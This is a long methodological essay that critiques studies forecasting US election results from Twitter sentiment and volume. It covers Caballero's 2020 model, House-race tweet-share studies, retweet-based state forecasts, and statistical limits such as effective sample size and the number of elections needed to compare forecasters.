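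Caballero also reported poor values of R-squared. That was likely in a period when the polls hardly moved, because even small errors are then larger than the variation in the polls. Suppose the polls over four days are 51.1, 51.2, 51.3 and 51.2, and a model is 0.3 points too high every day. The model's squared errors add up to 0.36 and the squared deviations from the mean to 0.02, so

R² = 1 − 0.36/0.02 = −17

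A model that came within 0.3 points of the polls every day would normally count as accurate, but its R-squared would be very poor. The poor values suggest that Caballero's model did not follow the small daily changes, but they are little help in judging how close it came to the right level.

Caballero concluded that the method did worse than the polls, but that the data were too scarce to judge its accuracy and it needed testing on more data. This conclusion is more careful than those of many of the earlier papers, which treated one good match as a success. It is also a fair judgment of how well the model tracks opinion, since four test days are too few to settle that.

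### What the model could have shown

The model was trained to predict the polls, but Caballero evaluated it against the actual vote. If it had predicted the polls perfectly, its MAE would have been 1.45, the same as the polling average's. It could have beaten the polls only if its errors in predicting them had brought its predictions closer to the vote.

Two invented forecasts show how much this depends on luck. If a model matches the final polling average for Biden but puts Trump 0.8 points lower, at 43.2, its MAE is 1.85, the same as Caballero's. If it instead puts Trump 0.8 points higher than the polls, at 44.8, its MAE is 1.05 and it easily beats them. Both models are equally far from the polls they were trained to match, but only the second looks successful.

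So with enough days, the study could have shown that tweets "replicate" the polls, but it had no dependable way to show that they "outperform" them. The main exception would be a late swing, which was unlikely in 2020, judging by the pollsters' own review.

Caballero also didn't report results for the model without the tweets, so their contribution is unknown. The previous day's poll was already an input, and simply repeating the last RealClearPolitics average would have given a forecast 1.45 points off the result, closer than the full model's. The tweet features may have made the model worse, or the algorithm may have been too flexible for 12 training rows. Running it again with only the polls would have helped separate these explanations.

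Caballero reported no persistence forecast for the four test days either.

### The same election with 109 days

*Derin makine öğrenmesi metoduyla sosyal medya verilerine dayalı seçim sonucu tahmini* (Sabuncu and Şen, 2021), a Turkish paper on forecasting the 2020 election with deep learning, uses 15.3 million tweets about Trump or Biden, drawn from 20.7 million collected between 1 July and 3 November. Some dates were lost, which left 109 days of data from before the election, more than five times as many as Caballero had.

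Their inputs were simpler than Caballero's. They used VADER to sort the tweets into positive, negative and neutral, then calculated five numbers for each candidate and day: the total number of tweets, the number in each category, and the positive count minus the negative count. The model's target was *The Economist*'s daily estimate of the two candidates' vote shares, which the magazine based on polls and economic indicators.

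There were 11.7 million tweets about Trump and 3.5 million about Biden, so a plain tweet count would have given Trump 77 percent of the two-party vote. He won 47.7. Sabuncu and Şen also found some odd correlations between the daily counts and *The Economist*'s estimates:

| Daily number of tweets | Trump | Biden |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | −0.47 |
| Positive | 0.52 | −0.47 |
| Negative | 0.47 | −0.46 |

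Taken literally, the results mean that praise and criticism both helped Trump and hurt Biden. Sabuncu and Şen concluded that the relationship was not linear and that machine learning could handle it better. A simpler explanation is that tweets about both candidates multiplied as the election approached, while *The Economist*'s estimates shifted slightly toward Trump. Tweets about Biden rose from about 4,500 on 1 July to 71,000 on 2 November. Over the same period, his estimated share slipped from 54.8 to 54.2 percent, and Trump's rose by the same amount because the two shares add up to 100. Anything that grew during the campaign would have correlated positively with Trump's share and negatively with Biden's.

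The researchers trained six algorithms. The best, a neural network with several layers, had an average error of about 0.21 points against *The Economist*'s estimates, and the worst had an average error of 0.24. Those errors look small, but the estimates themselves barely moved. The paper prints them for three days in July and for the last three days before the election, and the four daily changes in those two runs average 0.175 points. Four changes are far too few to prove that copying the previous day's estimate would have beaten the neural network, but they do suggest that this was the right baseline, and the study doesn't include it.

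The network predicted that Biden would win 54.09 percent of the vote and Trump 45.97 percent. The paper's summary gives the error as 1.7 percent, but this is the error for Trump alone, as a percentage of his vote share. He won 46.8 percent, so the network missed by 0.83 points, which is 1.77 percent of 46.8. It missed Biden's share by 2.79 points. The MAE for the two candidates is therefore 1.81 points, almost the same as Caballero's 1.85.

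*The Economist*'s shares leave out minor parties, but the actual shares that Sabuncu and Şen compared them with include votes for minor parties. On a two-party basis, Biden won 52.3 percent and the model was off by about 1.8 points for each candidate. The average error hardly changes, but the model's share for Trump is no longer close to his actual share.

*The Economist*'s own estimate for the day before the election was 1.9 points off on the same basis. After 109 days of training, the model reproduced the estimates it was trained on, including their error. This is the best available hint of how more days of training would have affected Caballero's model, although the two models had different inputs and Caballero's also used the previous day's poll.

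In a second forecast, Sabuncu and Şen gave the network the total number of tweets from the whole period instead of one day's. It predicted 60.2 percent for Biden and 47.8 percent for Trump, which adds up to 108. The inputs were dozens of times larger than those of a typical training day, and the model had no rule that the two shares must add up to 100. The network had not learned a relationship between tweets and votes that held when the time span changed.

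### Which polls a forecast beats

Caballero also cites a more successful forecast of the same election, *Prediction of USA November 2020 Election Results Using Multifactor Twitter Data Analysis* (Sabuncu, Balci and Akguller, 2020). According to Caballero, it used about 10 million tweets and a FARIMA model, had a mean absolute error of 1.52 points and outperformed the polls.

FARIMA is a version of ARIMA that differences a series only partly. Full differencing subtracts all of yesterday's value from today's. With a fractional order of 0.4, the model subtracts 0.4 times yesterday's value, 0.12 times the value from the day before, 0.064 times the one before that, and smaller and smaller fractions of earlier values. This removes some of the drift and keeps more of the series' long memory, which is useful if a change in opinion fades slowly over weeks.

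An error of 1.52 cannot beat the polling average that Caballero used, because the average's error was 1.5, or 1.45 before rounding. It can beat other polls, though. These are the errors of several forecasts of the 2020 result, in points per candidate:

| Forecast | Biden | Trump | MAE, share of all votes | MAE, two-party share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealClearPolitics average | 51.2% | 44.0% | 1.45 | 1.5 |
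| FiveThirtyEight average | 51.8% | 43.4% | 1.95 | 2.1 |
| *The Economist*, day before the election | 54.2% | 45.8% | 1.95 | 1.9 |
| Sabuncu and Şen's model | 54.1% | 46.0% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Copy of the 2016 result | 48.2% | 46.1% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Against FiveThirtyEight's average, 1.52 and Caballero's 1.85 both beat the polls, so the same forecast from the same 20 days would have counted as a success. FiveThirtyEight's average was also a serious benchmark. The two averages used largely the same polls but combined them differently, and in 2020 the simpler method happened to come closer.

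The ranking of the forecasts also depends on whether vote shares are calculated from all votes or only from votes for the two major parties. Copying the 2016 result does worse than the RealClearPolitics average with shares of all votes, but better than every other forecast in the table with two-party shares. Readers can't tell from Caballero's figure of 1.5 for the polls which kind of share the paper used, because the average's error rounds to 1.5 either way.

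Single polls are even easier to beat. Hill, in *Forecast Error*, a statistician's review of the 2020 predictions, converted five well-known national polls to two-party shares:

| Poll | MAE, two-party share |
|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1.4 |
| Rasmussen | 1.7 |
| NBC News | 3.1 |
| ABC News/*Washington Post* | 4.1 |
| CNN | 4.1 |
| **Average** | **2.9** |

The tweet model's errors of 1.52 and 1.85 are both lower than the errors of three of these five polls, and much lower than the average of the five errors. But this comparison favors the model, since a forecaster could also look up a polling average. Because the model takes a polling average as its input, it is fairer to compare it with that same average.

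The forecast that Sabuncu and colleagues published before the vote was also much less successful than an MAE of 1.52 suggests. Few researchers in this field had released a forecast before election day. They collected their tweets between 1 September and 21 October 2020. They argued that earlier studies had looked at only one factor at a time, such as the number of positive and negative tweets, the number of retweets or the number of people tweeting. Their model combined these factors into a single score for each party.

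The researchers' model projected scores for 3 November of −0.213 for the Democrats and 0.046 for the Republicans, and they wrongly concluded that the Republicans would narrowly win. When they applied the usual, simpler method of counting positive and negative tweets to the same data, it predicted that Biden would win by 9.22 points. Biden won by 4.5, so the simple count got the right winner but overstated his lead by almost 5 points, compared with 2.7 for the RealClearPolitics average.

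The party scores aren't vote shares, so they must be converted before an MAE can be calculated. The summary of that advance forecast mentions neither the 1.52 nor a FARIMA model, and both probably come from a later version or calculation. If Sabuncu and colleagues chose the conversion after the result was known, 1.52 measures how well a model could be made to fit the 2020 election, not how well it predicted it. The forecast they published in advance, which failed, is the stronger test.

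### A forecast of the states

The Electoral College chooses the US president, and nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. Tan, Wong and Lew (2026), in *Analysis of Social Media Trends for Political Election Predictions*, therefore predicted the winner of each state, using 1.75 million tweets about the 2020 election. They scored the tweets with both VADER and RoBERTa, a neural network that takes a word's context into account. Because people tweet more in some states than in others, they converted the scores into 14 relative measures, such as the difference in sentiment between the two candidates and the ratio of the number of tweets about each. A model made of many small decision trees then predicted each state's winner from these measures.

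The model was right about 70.6 percent of the states on average, the equivalent of 36 out of 51 with Washington, DC, included. Copying the 2016 winners would have got 46 right, or 90 percent. Tan and colleagues also report a score of 0.69 for how well the model ranks states. This is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen Biden state as more likely to go to Biden than a randomly chosen Trump state. Guessing would score 0.5, and ranking the states by Trump's margin in 2016 would score more than 0.99.

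The model's Electoral College total, however, was exactly right, at 306 votes for Biden and 232 for Trump. Since the model got about 15 states wrong, the mistakes must have cancelled out. For example, giving Minnesota to Trump and Missouri to Biden leaves the total unchanged, because each has 10 electoral votes. Such mistakes cannot be expected to cancel out again. Tan and colleagues present their method as an alternative to traditional polls, but their main results are about states won, not vote share, so there is no error in points to compare with the 1.85 or the 1.45.

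The tweets themselves may be a bigger problem. The final version of the Kaggle collection that Caballero used has 1.75 million rows, the same number as Tan and colleagues' data. The two studies may have used the same collection, though the matching size does not prove it. The collection runs until 8 November, the day after American news organisations declared Biden the winner. According to Baselight's copy of the description, it had only about 809,000 tweets after the volunteer added those from election day. Caballero's count for the same period is somewhat higher, perhaps because of a different cut-off time. If Tan and colleagues used all of the collection, more than half of their tweets were written after election day, when people were already discussing who had won each state.

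## What one election and twenty days of data can show

Caballero had 884,391 tweets, 19 rows of daily data and one election result. The number of tweets affects how well the study measured opinion on Twitter, and the number of rows affects how well the model could learn the link between tweets and polls. The election result is the only evidence on whether the forecast beat the polls, and collecting more tweets would not add another election to test it on.

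### What the tweets are worth

If 884,391 randomly chosen voters had each answered a poll, the usual formula would put the margin of error at 0.1 points. But people decide for themselves whether to tweet about a candidate. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows how to calculate what this costs. For any sample, random or not,

sample share − true share = *r* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

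Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ measures how divided the population is. In a close two-candidate race, σ is about 0.5. The last term, *r*, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and supporting the candidate. In a random sample, *r* differs from zero only slightly, by chance. It moves further from zero when one side's supporters are more likely to be in the sample.

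A very small *r* can cause a large polling error. If voters are evenly split, and 95 of every 10,000 Trump supporters answer polls compared with 105 of every 10,000 other voters, *r* is only −0.005, but Trump's share of the sample is 47.5 percent instead of 50.

The formula also gives the number of randomly chosen voters who would be just as informative. The expected squared error of a random sample of *m* people is σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the square of the error above, σ cancels and

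effective sample size = (*f*/(1 − *f*)) / *r*²

Meng estimated an *r* of about −0.005 for Trump voters, before any weighting, from a large online survey of the 2016 election. At a rough guess, all the polls in the last weeks of that campaign reached up to 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With this *r*, their answers were about as informative as those of 400 randomly chosen voters. The margin of error for 400 people is about 5 points, but a pollster who trusted the 2.3 million would have reported 0.06 points. Meng calls this false confidence, which grows with the size of the dataset, the Big Data Paradox.

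About 158 million people voted in 2020. If every one of the 884,391 tweets came from a different voter, *f* would be 0.0056, and with an *r* of 0.005 the effective sample size would be

(0.0056/0.9944) / 0.005² ≈ 225

A random sample of 225 has a margin of error of 6.5 points, which is little use in a close race.

Even 225 is too high, because many people tweet more than once. *Analysis of Twitter and YouTube during USelections 2020* (2020) collected 17.5 million tweets about the campaign from about 3 million users, or nearly six each. At that rate, 884,391 tweets would come from about 150,000 people, and with the same *r* they would be equivalent to a random sample of 38 voters. Some of those people could not vote in the United States. *Sentiment Analysis & Topic Modeling of the 2020 Presidential Election* (Gonzalez, Pekofsky and Suh, 2024) used the full version of the collection behind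 Caballero's study and could place only about 333,000 of its 1.75 million tweets in a US state. Most of the others may have had no usable location, but the collection also contains many tweets from Mexico, Germany, Italy and other countries.

### How biased Twitter samples have been

The value of 0.005 comes from a survey, not from Twitter. To estimate the effective size of a Twitter sample, it is easier to start from how far the sample missed the result. Meng's formula can be rearranged into

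effective sample size = σ² / (error)²

In a close race, this is 0.25 divided by the squared error, with the error written as a fraction (0.03 for 3 points).

Anuta, Churchin and Luo (2017), in *Election Bias*, collected about 3 million tweets from 750,000 US users during the 2016 campaign. They scored each user's tweets with VADER and counted the user as a voter for whichever candidate scored higher. This gave them 481,357 "votes", and Trump had 52.4 percent of them, 3.4 points more than his actual two-party share. Two other Twitter samples from earlier in this story are shown for comparison:

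| Sample | Error on two-party share | Worth about |
|---|---|---|
| Anuta and colleagues, 2016, users sorted by tone | 3.4 points, too high for Trump | 220 random voters |
| Bovet and colleagues, 2016, users sorted by stance | more than 18 points, too high for Clinton | 7 |
| Cerina and Duch, 2020, users labelled by people | about 16 points, too high for Biden | 10 |

These figures are rough because each comes from a single prediction error, but they suggest that 225 was optimistic for 2020. If the people in Caballero's collection leaned as far towards Biden as Cerina and Duch's sample did, they gave about as much information as ten random voters. Under the rearranged formula, more tweets don't help unless they also make the sample less biased.

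The 2016 samples missed in opposite directions, probably less because their users differed than because the researchers interpreted the tweets differently. Meng's formula assumes that the sample records people's opinions correctly, but VADER often misreads them. The 3.4 points therefore combine the error from who was sampled with the error from misreading their tweets, and the two may partly cancel. If they do, Anuta and colleagues' small miss was luck.

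Researchers can't calculate *r* from the sample alone, because the sample contains no information about the people missing from it. They can only calculate *r* after the election, when they know the true shares, and hope that it stays the same until the next one.

This can work for surveys. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated Meng's analysis for 2024 with the 60,000 people in the Cooperative Election Study, the successor to the survey that Meng used. The survey again had too few Trump voters. Among likely voters, *r* was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each estimated Trump's share only as accurately as a random sample of 12 to 22 voters would. The 4,222 people in Texas were equivalent to 19 random voters, and the 88 in Wyoming to 17.

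Those are raw samples. The survey's published weights remove most of the bias, but they use the 2024 result, so nobody could have applied them before the election. Chooi corrected the raw 2024 figures with the average *r* from 2016, which reduced the typical error on Trump's share in a state from 13 points to 5. Chooi notes that this worked because *r* was similar in both years. On Twitter, two ways of scoring tweets gave errors with opposite signs in the same election, so there is no stable *r* to apply to the next one.

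Meng's formula applies less well to a model like Caballero's than to a straight tweet poll. *Big data, big problems* (2021), part of a dispute over large surveys of Covid vaccination, argues that *r* does not show whether data are suitable for tracking trends. If Twitter always leans 16 points towards Democrats, the lean disappears when a researcher looks only at changes from one day to the next. Caballero's model took the level of support from the previous day's poll and used daily changes in the tweet scores, so a constant lean would have done it little harm. A changing lean would have harmed it, and the mix of people who tweet does change with the news. A researcher needs many days of data to find out whether the daily changes carry any information, and the small number of days was the study's greatest weakness.

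### Why twenty days count as one or two

From 15 to 19 October 2020, the RealClearPolitics average for Biden was 51.7, 51.2, 51.3, 51.3 and 51.3 percent. The last two values add almost no information to the first three.

Statisticians measure this with the autocorrelation φ, the correlation between one day's value and the next day's. If φ is the same throughout and the link fades steadily over longer gaps, the number of independent days that would give an equally good estimate of the average is about

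effective days = *n* × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

With a φ of zero, 20 days count as 20 independent days. With a φ of 0.5 they count as 6.7, and with 0.9, a plausible value for a polling average, they count as 1.05. The formula is an approximation for long series, and the exact calculation for 20 days with a φ of 0.9 gives 1.8. Twenty days of a slow-moving series give little more information about its average than one or two days chosen far apart.

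Caballero used three days of data to choose among five algorithms and four days to test the model. If the model's daily errors were as persistent as the polls, each period provided about as much information as 1.1 independent days.

Three days would be too few to choose an algorithm even if the days were independent. Suppose one of two algorithms is better and comes closer to the polls on 60 percent of days. The chance that it comes closer on at least two days out of three is 65 percent, so the worse algorithm would be chosen about a third of the time. With five algorithms, the best one is even less likely to be chosen. Caballero picked a linear support vector regression, which fits a straight-line relationship while penalising large coefficients, but another three days could easily have led to a different choice.

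### Seven coefficients from twelve rows

Caballero fitted separate models for Biden and Trump. Each used that candidate's five tweet measures and the previous day's poll as inputs. With the constant, each model had seven coefficients to estimate from 12 training rows.

An ordinary regression with so few rows will seem to work even if the inputs are random numbers. With *k* useless inputs and *n* rows, the expected R-squared on the training data is *k*/(*n* − 1). Here that is 6/11, so six useless inputs would appear to explain 55 percent of the variation in the polls. On new days, the typical error would be about 60 percent larger than the error from always predicting the average. With 120 rows instead of 12, the useless inputs would appear to explain 5 percent of the variation and would add about 3 percent to the error.

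Caballero's five algorithms all limit the size of the coefficients to reduce overfitting, and Caballero avoided tuning their settings for the same reason. But when inputs are on very different scales, this limit can suppress the ones with small values. In the five days of Biden data that the paper prints, the daily change in likes per follower never exceeds 0.002, while the change in follower-weighted sentiment reaches 1,224. For a change of 0.002 in likes per follower to move the forecast by even 0.1 points, its coefficient would have to be 50, and the algorithms penalise coefficients that large. Caballero doesn't mention putting the inputs on a common scale. Without that step, the engagement measures probably had almost no influence, and the study barely tested whether they help.

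### How many elections it takes

The model's error was 0.35 points larger than the polling average's in 2020, but the gap would have been different in another election. To tell whether the method is generally worse, a researcher would need to know how much the gap varies between elections.

Suppose that the gap has a standard deviation of 1 point from one election to the next. The usual formula for the number of elections needed is

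*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / true gap)²

The 1.96 is for a test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 is for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With a true gap of 0.35 points, *n* is (2.8/0.35)², or 64 presidential elections, which would take the United States 256 years to hold.

The standard deviation of 1 point is an assumption, but past forecasts suggest that it is about the right size. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, list the errors of several forecasts of the two-party vote from 2008 to 2020. FiveThirtyEight and the Princeton Election Consortium, which both relied on polls, missed by similar amounts in the first three elections. In 2020, FiveThirtyEight missed by 1.75 points and Princeton by 0.35. The gap between their errors has a standard deviation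 of about 0.8 points over the four elections. For FiveThirtyEight and the average of forecasts based on the economy and other "fundamentals", it is about 1.5. Four elections are too few to pin down a standard deviation, so it makes sense to try all three values:

| True gap between the methods | Elections needed if the standard deviation is 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 points | 41 | 64 | 144 |
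| 1 point | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| 2 points | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The smallest numbers of elections in the table are too low because the formula assumes that the researcher already knows the standard deviation. Even so, halving the gap quadruples the number of elections needed to detect it.

With a standard deviation of 1 point, Caballero's result is compatible with a true gap from 1.6 points in the tweet model's favour to 2.3 in the polls' favour. Even if the model is 0.35 points worse than the polls on average, it will still beat them in more than one election in three.

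A method that is exactly as good as the polls will beat them about half the time, so one win proves very little. Two wins in a row would happen by luck a quarter of the time, and five in a row about 3 percent of the time. These probabilities hold only if the researchers don't adjust the method after each result, because analysts have enough choices to produce a "win" in almost any single election.

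### Telling forecasters apart

Grimmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the best-known election forecasts, which give each candidate a probability of winning. They compared a pundit who flips a coin with a forecaster who is right 75 percent of the time, because FiveThirtyEight had picked the winner in three of the last four presidential elections. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5 percent chance of being ahead of the pundit and a 12.5 percent chance of being behind. Otherwise they are tied. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 percent chance of having called more winners than the pundit. A forecaster who is right 95 percent of the time needs six elections, and one who is right 55 percent of the time needs 559.

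Telling good forecasts apart is even harder. Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the exact truth, simulated thousands of years of elections from it, and tested how many elections it would take to show that the model was better than its rivals. When they scored the probabilities for each state, it took 21 elections to separate it from *The Economist*'s model. When they scored the average error in predicted electoral votes, even 1,000 elections were not enough.

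Fifty states and Washington, DC, vote in every presidential election, which seems to provide much more data. But when polls are wrong, they tend to be wrong in the same direction in many states. Grimmer and colleagues show that, if a forecaster's errors in any two states have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy after *T* elections with *N* states is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(*N* × *T*) + σ²ρ/*T*

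Adding states shrinks only the first term. By the formula, *N* correlated states carry as much information as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, 51 states are equivalent to 3.2. Using 3,000 counties instead would raise this to 3.3 at most, and would probably lower it, because neighbouring counties are more alike than states. Even if state forecasts were no noisier than national ones, using them would only reduce the 64 elections to 20, which would take 80 years. Elections in different countries and years are closer to independent, so they are a better source of extra data.

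The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helped build *The Economist*'s model, disagreed with part of this in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He argued that counting only wins and losses ignores the margin. Forecasts based on the economy and similar information predicted the easy Republican win in 1984 and the easy Democratic win in 1996, while a coin flip would have given the losers an even chance. In Gelman's view, forecasts scored on the predicted margin are already clearly better than a coin flip.

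Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who is right 85 percent of the time would need 48 years to reliably beat the coin flipper, and longer to beat a pundit who can recognise an obvious landslide. But they again counted only winners, so they didn't address the point about margins. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight suggested comparing forecasts with a tougher opponent that copies each state's last result, and scoring them on vote share.

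Gelman is right about coin flips, but the disagreement matters less for Caballero's question because the calculation of 64 elections already uses vote shares. The number is large because the comparison is with the polling average, which is a good forecast. Both sides agree about comparisons between good forecasts. Gelman writes that elections can rule out very bad models, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99 percent chance of winning in 2016, but cannot rank the reasonable ones by accuracy.

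### Would months of tweets settle it?

Caballero mainly recommended using more data. Most voters knew who the nominees would be by June, so tweets from then on would have provided months of data. Caballero says this would be enough to determine conclusively whether the tweet features can do better than the polls.

June to election day is 156 days. With a φ of 0.9, those days are worth about eight independent days for estimating an average, which is better than one or two but still not many. They are worth more for estimating the correlation between tweets and polls, because φ in the formula becomes the product of the two series' autocorrelations, and tweet scores vary more from day to day than polls do. If the tweet score has an autocorrelation of 0.5 and the polls have 0.9, the product is 0.45, so 20 days are worth about 8 independent ones and 156 days are worth about 59.

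With 8 independent days, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a link only if the true correlation is about 0.86, which is implausibly high for tweets. With 59, a correlation of about 0.36 is enough. A researcher with tweets from June onwards could also run the model with and without the tweet features on two months of test days and compare both with the persistence forecast. This would be a fair test of whether tweets help predict the polls, at least in that campaign.

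Using all 156 days of data would not show whether the method predicts votes better than the polls do, because there would still be only one result to test it against, that of 3 November. The extra days would mostly help the model reproduce the polls, including their error, as happened in the 109-day study.

Caballero acknowledges part of this a few paragraphs later, writing that beating the polls in this one race would not be conclusive and that the method would also have to forecast future elections. The paper also recommends testing the method on past presidential elections. That is sensible, but Twitter started in 2006 and has existed for only five of them, from 2008 to 2024. With five elections and a standard deviation of 1 point, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between the tweet model and the polls only if the gap is at least 1.25 points. The polls' error is usually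 between 1 and 1.5 points per candidate, so a tweet model would have to be nearly perfect to beat them by that much.

Caballero also recommends better sentiment scoring, more accounts and more platforms. These might make the model more accurate, but unless the improvement were large, proving it would take just as many elections.

### What a small study can establish

A small study can show that a method is feasible. Caballero built a complete forecast, from raw tweets to vote shares, with free data and standard software, and published the code. The paper also describes an obstacle to getting data. One suitable collection had 868 million tweets, but Twitter's rules allowed its creators to publish only the tweets' ID numbers. Anyone who wanted the text had to retrieve it from Twitter, and an ordinary account was limited to 500,000 tweets a month, so retrieving the whole collection would have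 taken about 145 years.

One election can also expose a large bias. If a method usually came within 2 points, a miss of 25 points would be practically impossible, so the 2025 New Jersey result was enough to show that raw post counts on X do not reliably measure support. The Pirate Party's result in Germany showed the same for mention counts. Neither study needed a significance test or a second election, because the miss was more than ten times the error a useful forecast can have.

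For the same reason, a single study can refute a claim that a method is reliably accurate, but can't confirm one. Suppose someone says that a method picks the winner 95 percent of the time. If so, the chance of two wrong calls in two independent elections would be 1 in 400. Two correct calls would be weak support, since a coin flipper gets both right a quarter of the time. After one correct call, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the method's failure rate is 95 percent, which excludes almost nothing. After ten correct calls in a row, the limit is still 26 percent.

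Caballero's error of 1.85 points is too small to reveal a large bias, and one correctly predicted winner does not show that the method is accurate. Without the polls as an input, a forecast from the same tweets might have missed by much more, and 20 days of data would have been enough to show that.

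## Tests on many races, later elections and forecasts made in advance

A presidential election gives one national result every four years, but Americans also elect all 435 members of the House every two years, and each state votes separately for president. Several researchers have used these races to compare a single year's tweets with dozens or hundreds of results. Others have used a model from one election to predict the next, or published a forecast before the vote.

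### Hundreds of House races

DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues (2013), in *More Tweets, More Votes*, worked from a random sample of about a tenth of all the tweets posted in the three months before the elections of 2010 and 2012. Of these 3.6 billion tweets, 542,969 named a Republican or Democratic candidate for the House. The team left out districts where one of the two parties had no candidate, which gave them 406 races in 2010 and 389 in 2012. For each race they calculated the Republican's share of the tweets that named either candidate, then fitted a straight line. For 2010 it was

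Republican vote share = 37.0 + 0.268 × (Republican tweet share)

A Republican with 40 percent of the tweets would get 47.8 percent of the vote, and one with 60 percent would get 53.1. Tweet share explained 26 percent of the variation in vote share. The slope was similar in 2012, at 0.288, and it hardly changed with only the tweets from August, September or October, whereas the German tweet counts of 2009 depended heavily on the dates. Counting users instead of tweets also made little difference, so a few busy accounts had not produced the result.

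Like any tweet count, this measure treats attacks as support, including the team's own example, "Nancy Pelosi should be impeached". The researchers suggest that people more often mention names they like, or that strong candidates attract more talk from both supporters and opponents.

They then added controls for each district, including whether the Republican was the incumbent, John McCain's share of the 2008 presidential vote, racial make-up, and how often CNN mentioned the candidates. The model now explained 92 percent of the variation, and the coefficient for tweet share fell from 0.268 to 0.022. It was still statistically significant, but going from none of the tweets to all of them was worth only 2.2 points of the vote, while being the incumbent was worth 11. By the published figures, tweet share adds less than half a percentage point to the variation explained. The team had no model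 with these controls for 2012 because the states had just redrawn their district boundaries.

One of the researchers, Fabio Rojas, wrote in *The Washington Post* that their Twitter data had picked the winner in 404 of the 406 races in 2010. Nagler (2013), in *No, You Can't Predict US Congressional Election Outcomes with Tweet Shares*, pointed out that this is contradicted by a graph in the researchers' paper, which shows many Republicans who had most of the tweets and lost, and many who had fewer and won. Nagler guessed that the 404 came from the full model, which was fitted to the same 406 races. Even if that model got 404 right, most of its accuracy came from incumbency and the McCain vote.

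Gelman (2013), in *The Tweets-Votes Curve*, also objected to the paper's statement that "social media matters", since a correlation does not show that tweets influence votes. He thought tweets might be more useful in races with several candidates or little information, because most House races are easy to predict without them. The researchers made the related argument that their method is useful because few House races have polls. But a forecaster without polls still has the last election's result, and the study does not show that tweets would have improved on it in forecasting a future race.

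### Retweets and the states in 2020

In *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 543 million retweets and quote tweets about the 2020 presidential election. They scored each user from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right), based on the political leaning of the news outlets whose material the user shared, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They then counted the left-wing and right-wing users in each state, including only users whose profiles named a place in the United States.

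A state's ratio of left-wing to right-wing users had a correlation of 0.84 with Biden's margin over Trump. A cutoff of 2.88 left-wing users for every right-wing one best separated the two candidates' states, putting 46 of the 50 on the correct side. The other four, Nevada, Arizona, Georgia and New Hampshire, voted for Biden but fell below the cutoff. The sample leaned so far left that in a state where the vote was tied, about 74 percent of the left-wing and right-wing users combined would have been left-wing.

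The team also built a more detailed model based on which kinds of outlet each kind of user retweeted, such as extreme-right users retweeting extreme-right media. Seven kinds of user and seven kinds of outlet make 49 combinations, and they kept the 30 that were not extremely rare. They dropped the ten states with the most lopsided results, then Connecticut and Delaware, which had too much influence on the fit. That left 38 states for 30 inputs, so to limit overfitting they used a method that sets most coefficients to zero and repeated it on 10,000 random resamples of the states. Seven combinations had nonzero coefficients in more than half of the resamples.

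How well this model did depends on which states are used to score it:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| R-squared on the 38 states used to fit the final model | 0.829 |
| Average R-squared on states left out of each resample | 0.447 |
| Winners picked by the final model | 47 of 50 states |

The 0.447 is a fairer measure than the 47 states called correctly, because the model behind those calls was trained on the results of 38 of the states and most of the other 12 were safe. The three errors were Michigan, Nevada and Arizona, where the margins were under 3 points.

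In the main text, Li and colleagues compare their model only with versions fitted to shuffled results, not with state polls or past votes. Each shuffle randomly gave every state another state's margin. None of the 10,000 shuffled versions did as well as the original, so retweets do carry some information about how a state votes. Copying the 2016 winners would have got 45 of the 50 states right in 2020. The states' 2016 and 2020 margins have a correlation of about 0.99, while the model's predictions have an average correlation of 0.76 with the margins in states left out of the fitting.

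No one could have made this forecast before the election, because the state figures pool tweets from December 2019 to February 2021, including retweets from the three months after the vote. The researchers present their results as associations and leave building a predictive model to future work.

### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

Testing a model on states left out of the fit guards against overfitting to the peculiarities of a single state, such as Ohio. But the left-out states voted on the same day, for the same candidates and after the same campaign, and their tweets came from the same platform with the same mix of users. If any of these conditions had been different, the model would have been wrong in nearly every state at once.

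If a third of left-wing users in every state quit Twitter before the next election and nobody changed their vote, each state's ratio of left-wing to right-wing users would fall by a third. A state with a ratio of 4 would drop to 2.7, below the cutoff of 2.88, and the method would give it to the Republicans. It would do the same with every other state that started between 2.88 and 4.32. A researcher counting states would see many separate mistakes, although they all had one cause. Resampling the 50 states of 2020 a million times would not reveal this risk, because every resample would reflect the same 2020 mix of users.

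This is also why, in the calculation of how many elections are needed for a fair comparison, 51 states with correlated errors counted as about three independent ones. Many races in one year can show whether a party gets more votes in places with more tweets for it, but testing whether the numbers in the formula hold from one year to the next requires data from another year.

### From 2010 to 2012

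Huberty (2013), in *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, ran that test on House races by training models on the 2010 election and using them to forecast the 2012 election. Starting each September, he collected about 260,000 tweets naming candidates in 313 districts in 2010 and 1.3 million in 369 districts in 2012. Before training, he removed tweets unrelated to politics, such as those about the sportscaster Stephen Smith, who shared a name with a California candidate.

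His main model learned from pairs of adjacent words instead of a tweet count or a lexicon. The program replaced each candidate's name with a marker for the party, so it could learn what people tended to write about Democrats who lost rather than about a particular person. It then combined several standard algorithms to learn how word pairs related to results. The most useful pairs were ones like "congressman" followed by the marker for a Democrat, which show who holds the seat. Others referred to issues, such as the 2010 health care reform.

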